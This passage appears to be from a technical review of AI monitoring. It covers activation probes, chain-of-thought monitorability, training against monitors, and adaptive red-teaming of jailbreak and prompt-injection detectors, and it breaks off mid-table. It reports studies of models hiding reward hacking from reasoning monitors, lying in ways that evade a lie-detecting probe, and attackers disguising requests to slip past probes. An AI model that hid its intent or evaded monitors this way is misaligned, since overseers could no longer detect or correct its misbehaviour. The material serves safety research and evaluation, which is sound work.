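The same prompt can produce slightly different activations on different occasions, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the number format and on how many requests a server processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models under one set of conditions and tested them under others. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or legitimate.

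The differences were negligible for probes that read the prompt. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. With the most precise number format, varying only the number of requests changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

Probes that read the model's reply were less consistent, because rounding can make the model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the reply. With a common low-precision format, changing the number of requests caused a quarter of replies to diverge by the twentieth token. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they matched. The correct verdict did not change, because the probes were judging the original message.

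If the probe reads only the prompt, an attacker who resubmits a blocked prompt unchanged will therefore gain almost nothing from rounding. If it reads the reply, each attempt may give the attacker a new chance, because the reply can differ.

### Moving a probe to another model

Developers release new models often, and a probe trained on one model doesn't work on another. Each model arranges its activations differently, so the numbers a probe relies on have a different meaning in another model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), standard probes did no better than chance when moved between two models with the same number and size of layers.

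Their solution is to describe each text by how it compares with a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long list g, then calculate the angle between a text x and each anchor a:

angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| × |g(a)|) )

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the model's size. The researchers train a probe on these angles in one model and use it unchanged in another. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label new examples.

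When the probes were moved, their AUC for detecting unsafe replies fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. Since 0.5 is chance, they kept about 81% and 90% of their advantage over guessing. Anchored probes also held up better than standard ones in tests on fine-tuned versions of two models.

The method is less dependable with unfamiliar families of models. On the second dataset, the AUC was 0.88 for OLMo 3 7B but only 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. A moved probe for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the activations contained information that the moved probe missed. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate, which is already far higher than most operators could accept. A developer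 could use a moved probe as a stopgap while collecting labelled examples from the new model, but would have to test it first.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can keep whichever changes lower a probe's score, whereas ordinary typing errors and rounding noise are not chosen for that effect. If misses were independent, an attacker who tried ten mistyped versions of a malicious message would have a 79% chance of getting at least one past a probe that misses 14.6% of them. An attacker can also choose where to put the errors. David and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which errors aimed at harmful keywords cut the accuracy of probes from about 95% to about 80%.

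Kramár and colleagues' automated red-teaming is closer to a real attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request to hide its purpose, and a separate check confirmed that the protected model's reply was at least as harmful as an unguarded Gemini's reply to the original request. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of these rewritten requests, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt.

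The researchers also let the attacking model try up to ten times, telling it after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions helped more, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time if every request were equally vulnerable. The failure to learn from feedback may be due more to the attacking model's limits than to the probes' strength, because Anthropic's automated system has since matched or beaten the best human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers.

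Fixes for accidental failures may not help much against disguised requests. Reading the model's activity a few tokens later works for typos because their effect fades, but the effect of a disguise that changes how the model interprets the whole request may not fade at all. Flash, which missed 21% of the red-teaming set, was better than the probe at detecting these disguised requests. However, a cascade never sends Flash the ones that get a very low probe score.

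Bakker and Louizos's results may also help attackers. If a probe trained on one model also works on another, an attacker could train a probe on an open model and practise against it before attacking a private one. It is unclear how well this would work, because the researchers tested changes of model and data rather than attacks. A monitored model may also learn to evade a probe if its developer trains the model against the probe's score.

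### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property that its developer chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in words, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

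But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that helps with the reconstruction but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, which is practical in an audit but much harder in a monitor that has to act within seconds. The tool also needs a copy of the model to write each description, so it lacks a probe's main advantage.

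*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler method, the Jacobian lens. It lists concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given point, even if they never appear in its reply. The lens uses measurements of how small changes in the activations affect later ones, averaged over many tokens, and some tokens add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

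Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team worries that models will do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A tool that helps an investigator understand one incident can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the investigator can check its results. A monitor used on millions of conversations needs known miss and false-positive rates, including when people are trying to mislead it.

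## Does a model's written reasoning stay readable when training pushes against it?

A developer's training can make a monitor fail. If the developer penalises a model for reasoning that the monitor flags, the model may stop writing about its misbehaviour but keep misbehaving. Faulty rewards can also make reasoning less revealing, even when nobody grades the reasoning itself. Researchers have restored some of the lost readability with further training, though so far mostly in small experiments.

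### Two ways to avoid a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more likely. Suppose a developer wants a coding model to stop cheating on its tests and uses

reward = task reward − λ × [monitor flags the reasoning]

The task reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, the bracket equals 1 when the monitor raises a flag, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the rewards when λ is 1 and the model can solve the task.

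| Policy | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes nothing suspicious | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training discourages open cheating, but this reward gives it no reason to prefer honest work to hidden cheating. On hard tasks, it favours hidden cheating. If honest attempts pass with probability p and the monitor flags cheating with probability d, cheating earns more whenever

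1 − λ·d > p

With p = 0.4 and λ = 1, cheating raises the model's expected reward unless the monitor catches at least 60% of it. Tripling the penalty lowers that threshold to 20%. But d, the share of cheating that the monitor catches, can change during training because the model writes the text that the monitor reads. If the model learns to cheat without triggering any flags, d falls to 0 and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

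*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's model learned to hide its intent. The monitor caught more reward hacking when it read the model's reasoning than when it read only the model's actions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, note that Baker and colleagues knew which attempts were really hacks but used this knowledge only for evaluation. A developer without that knowledge would have seen the monitor's flags disappear and might have thought the problem was solved.

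### Why reasoning is readable in the first place

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and government institutes argue for protecting readable reasoning. They give two reasons why a monitor can learn from it. The first, necessity, is that today's models can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before they produce each token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

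Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part will appear in the text. Necessity also weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing anything out, and training may remove the propensity. Grading the reasoning for style, length or politeness puts direct pressure on it. Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too.

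Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.

### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most extensive set of tests, which are of three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests check whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect something about the output, such as reward hacking.

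The main measure is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks it over the course of training, gives the basic version:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

On g-mean², a monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that leading reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall, and that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. A score of 0.8 could mean 80% detection with no false positives, or 89% detection with about 10% false positives. The second monitor would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms on ordinary traffic, so g-mean² is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a monitor is ready to use.

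Intervention tests need a correction because some of the behaviour would have happened anyway. Suppose a model cheats on 67% of tasks with an intervention and 15% without it. The intervention then accounts for (67 − 15)/67, or 78%, of the cheating. If the monitor flags 39% of all the cheating, its corrected detection rate is 39/78, or 50%. This correction assumes that the intervention caused every case the monitor flags. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the aim is to detect outcomes that would not have occurred without the intervention, but the score uses only what did occur. Comparing answers with and without the intervention can show that it mattered on average, but not which answers it changed.

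Chance can also distort the results. The developers of Beam, a language model, sampled 30 answers to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. They used some of the answers to choose prompts where the intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Using the same answers for both would have favoured prompts where luck had exaggerated the effect.

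Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a simpler approach in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). They recommend this for tracking a model's default behaviour but say it can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

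### Influences that never reach the page

High scores may partly reflect easy tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks that contained an irrelevant detail. For example, a user choosing between airlines might mention in passing that one has been criticised for its labour practices. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on the detail and not to admit it.

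Models tended to mention the direct instruction in their reasoning, so the monitor caught 60–94% of the changes in behaviour that the instruction caused. When the detail came up only in passing, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth. The g-mean² scores for details mentioned in passing were 0.16, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.81. The monitor had been told exactly which detail to look for, so a monitor in ordinary use would probably have done worse.

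A developer's instructions could make detection even harder. On everyday choices such as booking a flight, system prompts meant to keep models focused on the task cut detection from 16% to as low as 5%. The models stopped mentioning the biasing detail, but it still influenced their answers. Penalizing a model for cheating can similarly lead it to hide the cheating rather than stop.

Duzan and Stickland also tested the necessity argument by replacing the detail with a chain of facts that a model had to work through in writing to learn which option the detail concerned. Detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the idea that reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. Most of these influences were mild biases, so the results are weaker evidence about elaborate plans to cause harm, which should take more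 reasoning.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers have sometimes graded a model's reasoning during training by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that some of its graders had also read reasoning during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

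OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm, partly because its models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

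The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The company's training runs may be so large that even this share exceeds the training in most published experiments on the subject. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same, because the tests measure other things. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

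### When the reward itself is wrong

Training can make reasoning less revealing even when no grader or monitor reads it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), the training reward conflicted with the prompt's instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded the model for going over it. Another required fair scores for two chatbot replies but rewarded favouring the one from Gemini. A third required working code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on each faulty reward and control models on the correct one.

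By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards were hacking 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying under the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. The monitor's average g-mean² was 0.13, which is below the score for flipping a coin, but it was still more useful than a coin because its errors were mostly missed hacks rather than false alarms.

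This is probably because models tend to reason about their instructions, and a reward that depends only on the output does not encourage them to mention anything else. The reasoning could still affect the output without looking suspicious. In the word-limit task, for example, the reasoning often listed many topics to cover. When Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to an untrained model, the model broke the limit about as often as when they gave it reasoning that openly stated the aim.

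A more capable monitor raised the g-mean² by only 0.09. Yan and Hewitt raised it more by changing the training. They had a language model compare high- and low-reward attempts and describe what the reward seemed to favour. Then they trained the original model again, showing it the description in half of its attempts but updating it as if it had seen only the normal prompt. The model learned to state the aim without seeing the description, in lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Detection rose from 18% to 85%, and the average g-mean² from 0.13 to 0.37.

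This made the hacking more visible but barely reduced it, and the models still hacked 79% of the time. It also increased false positives on correctly trained models, especially on the reply-scoring task. A developer with an accurate description of a faulty reward would usually do better to fix the reward. The method is more useful for discovering the fault, or when a better reward isn't available.

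Rewarding shorter reasoning, which developers do to save money, has mixed effects. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a length penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to reason about reward hacking in Chinese. In *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026), a length penalty shortened the reasoning on coding problems but increased the share of answers with heavy padding from 27% to 37%. Padding here means text written after the model had settled on its answer.

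### Training reasoning to be informative

A monitor can't find information that isn't there. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on how much reading the reasoning can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the behaviour of interest, given the prompt. It measures how much a reader who has seen the prompt can learn about the behaviour from the reasoning. If I is 0.02, even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points over one that reads only the prompt, and if I is 0, it gains nothing. This may be why a stronger monitor helped Yan and Hewitt so little.

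In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues train models to make their reasoning more informative about their outputs. The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt, and each pair earns

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | reasoning) over all the chains)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so before the division the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. No monitor takes part, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

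The full method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much training can change the outputs that follow from a given chain of thought, which makes it harder for the model to turn its reasoning into a private code. The researchers tried it on a small coding model that had already learned to hide from a monitor that it was cheating on tests.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the task | Cheating detected | False positives |
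|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded only for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Method without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The version without the limit detected the largest share of cheating, but roughly three quarters of its flags would be false, versus about a fifth for the full method. It also solved fewer than half as many tasks as the full method. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, since a model rewarded only for length wrote about as much as the model trained with the full method, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

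Much of the benefit came from better behaviour. The repaired model more often wrote reasoning that led to correct code. The remaining cheating was easier to spot, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of it.

The method did better on a larger model that had learned to deny product defects to customers. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor's detection of them rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In a third experiment, training for shorter reasoning had reduced monitorability, and the method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether these gains would last through further training or hold up against a model that adapts to evade monitoring.

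### Training against a probe

The same problem arises when a probe supplies the reward. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe to detect lies from a model's activations, then used it to help label examples for further training. Their scheme gave a truthful reply a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie when they don't notice it. If the probe catches a fraction d of lies, a model that lies at random earns on average

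2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

which is more than the 1 it would earn for honesty only if d is below a third. Yet with reinforcement learning, models lied in over 85% of replies once the probe's detection rate fell below about 75%. They could do this profitably because they weren't lying at random. They had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe missed.

Models stayed honest under other conditions, such as when the probe caught more than 90% of lies or when training strongly penalized drifting away from an honest starting model. Training on a fixed set of paired replies, which gives the model less chance to discover what gets past the probe, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

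These conditions can conflict with the needs of a live monitor. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 91% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, but about 68% at a rate of 0.1%. An operator screening ordinary traffic might well choose the lower rate, but training against the probe at that setting would be riskier.

Two later experiments went better. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward a Google model for correcting its own factual errors. The full system, which also used probes to find errors after training, cut errors by 58%. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Parekh and Goyal used a probe in training to discourage padded reasoning. In an audit on coding problems after training, the probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly. A separate language model that never saw the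 probe's scores also rated the reasoning as less padded.

In all three experiments, the probe that supplied the training signal read activations from an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model in training could lower its score only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own activations. That evidently isn't enough protection, because Cundy and Gleave's models still learned wording that got past the probe. A more important difference may be that their scheme rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, while the other two offered no such bonus for errors or padding. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could still teach their model to evade the probes.

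### Should monitors ever supply a training signal?

Critics have called training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Their best argument is that developers need some evidence about a model that training hasn't influenced, just as a teacher needs exam questions that the pupils haven't seen. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector and the detector then flags no lies, the model may have become honest or learned to evade the detector, and the developer can no longer use the detector to find out which. This matters most for serious deception, where there may be no other way to check.

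Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward, so in his view a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. The results above fit this view, since evasion appeared where lying earned the most reward.

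Nanda defends research on these methods rather than their immediate use in leading models. He worries more about retraining a probe throughout training, because the model may end up with activations that no probe can read. A fixed probe seems safer, because the developer can probably train a new one afterwards. A commenter on his post suspects that reinforcement learning would teach a model to evade other probes as well, in which case keeping a spare probe would offer little protection. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* supports research on the general idea but agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models.

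There is a similar disagreement about written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect it, but accept that supervising it could be justified if this greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the reasoning only slightly harder to monitor. The case for using a monitor in training is strongest where the developer can check the result another way, as with padding or factual errors, and much weaker where that monitor is the only one that can detect a model deceiving its developer.

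Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't protect it completely. Suppose a held-out monitor misses 10% of deceptive models, and a developer discards every model it flags and trains another. If every training run produces a deceptive model, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass.

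## How should a monitor's robustness be tested?

A monitor's measured miss rate depends on the attacks that testers choose. Static tests use a fixed set of known attacks and are easy to repeat, so developers can use them to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. In adaptive tests, attackers study the particular monitor and revise their attacks based on how it responds, as a real opponent would. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

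### What the adaptive attackers did

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write better attempts. Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth family, people wrote attacks by hand in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Unlike a test that uses only a list of old attacks, all four repeat a cycle in which the attacker proposes something, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write new ones.

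Six of the twelve defences were monitors. Four of these were stand-alone detectors that looked for planted instructions, and two checked whether planted text had changed a model's behaviour. The other six defences relied on special prompts or extra training. One of them was Meta SecAlign, the model that ignored planted instructions when Huang and colleagues used it to write training examples. Its developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

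The table shows the four detectors' results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks and encounters text planted to redirect it. Each detector protected an agent built on either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Static attacks (Gemini) | Adaptive search (Gemini) | Ordinary tasks completed (GPT-5 Mini) | Static attacks (GPT-5 Mini) | Adaptive search (GPT-5 Mini) |
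|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |

With Gemini, the search got past three of the detectors in at least 90% of scenarios and past PIGuard in 71%. A static test can reveal little about a detector. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attacks never worked even without a detector, so a detector that did nothing would have got a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded on that model in 75% of scenarios both without a detector and with PromptGuard.

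These percentages are close to worst-case miss rates rather than ordinary ones, because the search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario and needed only one to work. The detectors did slow the attacker down. Against Gemini, a successful search typically needed 13 attempts without a detector and between 21 and 46 with a detector. That delay might help an operator who bans accounts after a few flags, unless the attacker can practise somewhere the operator can't see.

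### Do testers still need people?

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the people, as a group, succeeded in all 29.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred contestants tried each scenario while the search ran only once on each. If every scenario were equally hard and runs were independent, at least one of three runs of the search would have succeeded 97% of the time. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. Individual contestants did not clearly beat the search. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

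Automated attackers have also improved since 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's system matched or beat the best human submission on every combination of classifier and question it tried. This weakens the argument that people find attacks machines miss, but some of the argument still holds. The search in Nasr and colleagues' experiment produced only strategies that the researchers already recognised, and a monitor's developer has probably trained it on those. Contestants also succeeded without knowing which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The researchers recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, which should make them even more effective.

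They also suggest that anyone who builds a defence should spend some time trying to break it by hand, since the builder is often best placed to find its weaknesses. This costs much less than a bounty programme.

### Stating the attacker's access and budget

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports what the attacker could see. The search that Nasr and colleagues used to attack the detectors received the detectors' flags and confidence scores after each attempt. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email would usually see neither, so the results apply to a better-informed attacker than many operators face.

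Testing against this stronger attacker is still sensible, because designs tend to leak and secrecy may protect less than it seems to. MELON, one of the defences, runs an agent a second time with a different instruction and raises a flag if the agent takes the same action anyway. Its developers relied on attackers not knowing about the second run. On one model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, so secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An operator should test with full access to find out what to repair, and also with the access that real attackers have to estimate the current risk.

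A test report should also state how much computing power the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. In their view, a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. An operator who only needs to make misuse slow and easy to notice might reasonably disagree, and would want to know how long the attack took.

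The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so starting again would probably have helped more than continuing. A useful description of a test would therefore include the number of separate runs, the time and computing power spent, and what the attackers knew about the defence. It would also explain how the attacks were selected. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found that one agent monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how testers had chosen the attacks.

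### Reporting false positives at the same threshold

Any detector can resist attack better by flagging more inputs, including harmless ones. PIGuard looks like the strongest of the four detectors, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that some detectors would keep even their modest robustness if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

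A developer can create the same illusion by accident if it reports the two error rates at different thresholds. The hypothetical monitor with bell-curve scores, described earlier, detects 98% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 54% at a rate of 0.001%. If a summary listed "98% detection" and "0.001% false positives", each figure would be correct, but the monitor can't achieve both at once. The false-positive rate has to be measured at the threshold that the attackers faced.

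A monitor's refusal rate should also be measured on realistic traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, which made the systems roughly comparable for red-teaming. On Anthropic's own traffic, the four systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The public collection was good enough for setting a threshold but would have given a poor estimate of how many customers each system would block.

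### Checking the grader

In a jailbreak test, testers have to decide whether each reply that got past the monitor was harmful. Red-teaming can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so testers usually have a language model grade them. The grader is also a classifier, and attacks can fool it in much the same ways as they fool a monitor.

An automated attacker may raise its score without showing anything meaningful about the defence, even if nobody intends it to. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model was supposed to make another model produce a certain phrase. It learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out cases like this.

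Graders can do badly even when nobody is optimising against them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 replies that one grader had considered harmful and, by the paper's counts, judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) to be harmful. (The paper appears to print the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.) Four other graders then judged a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

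This was a hard test because the researchers left out every reply that the first grader had marked as safe, including nearly all the obvious refusals. The graders would score much better on a typical mixture of replies. But a red-teaming report is mostly about the replies that a grader has marked as harmful, so errors on those matter most.

Grading errors can change which attack looks best. One method in the study, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 10,000 harmless replies. At one error in 1,000, a false success is almost certain. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of reported successes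 that people confirmed.

A panel of graders did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers got better results by collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of a grader's reported successes are real and its errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five is real. If only 22% are real, it takes 13 to reach 95%. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, though, so people should still read some of the replies.

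A grader can also make a monitor look too strong. A disguise that gets a harmful reply past the monitor may also hide the harm from the grader, so the test records a failed attack. The scoring rule can magnify small errors like this. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, which language models graded, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it produced detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions. Suppose the grader has an independent 10% chance of missing each detailed answer. An attack that produces exactly six would then go uncounted 47% of the time, because the grader must recognise all six.

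If people label a sample of replies, a tester can correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, which in terms of attacks is

true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

where d is the share of harmful replies that the grader marks as harmful and f is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful. Suppose a grader reports success in 10% of a very large number of attempts, with d = 90% and f = 8%. The true rate is (10 − 8)/(90 − 8), or about 2.4%. Most of the reported successes were false.

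The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of d and f. If those estimates came from 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 9%. Labelling 1,000 harmless replies instead of 50 would narrow the interval to roughly 0.3–4.4%. Labelling more harmful replies would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from f when most attacks fail. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of reply to label more of.

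A formula cannot make up for a bad grader, because as the grader approaches chance, d and f become nearly equal, and dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when people have labelled only a few examples. The labelled replies need to come from the same attack and the same protected model as the test, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varied with both. Changing the grader's prompt can also change its judgments a lot, according to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, so a tester comparing two monitors should use the same grader and prompt for both.

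### How much do a few vulnerabilities show?

Even with perfect grading, testers often find too few serious vulnerabilities to compare two monitors reliably. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older design and one in 198,000 against its final system. The rate per query fell by nearly three quarters, but the drop might be due to chance.

If every query had the same small, independent chance of exposing a vulnerability, the number found would follow a Poisson distribution:

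P(k found) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of vulnerabilities that testers would find if they repeated the test many times. An exact 95% interval excludes any μ for which a count at least as high as the actual one, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For a count of one, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If μ were 5.6, testers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. Dividing the limits by the number of queries gives the intervals below.

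| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
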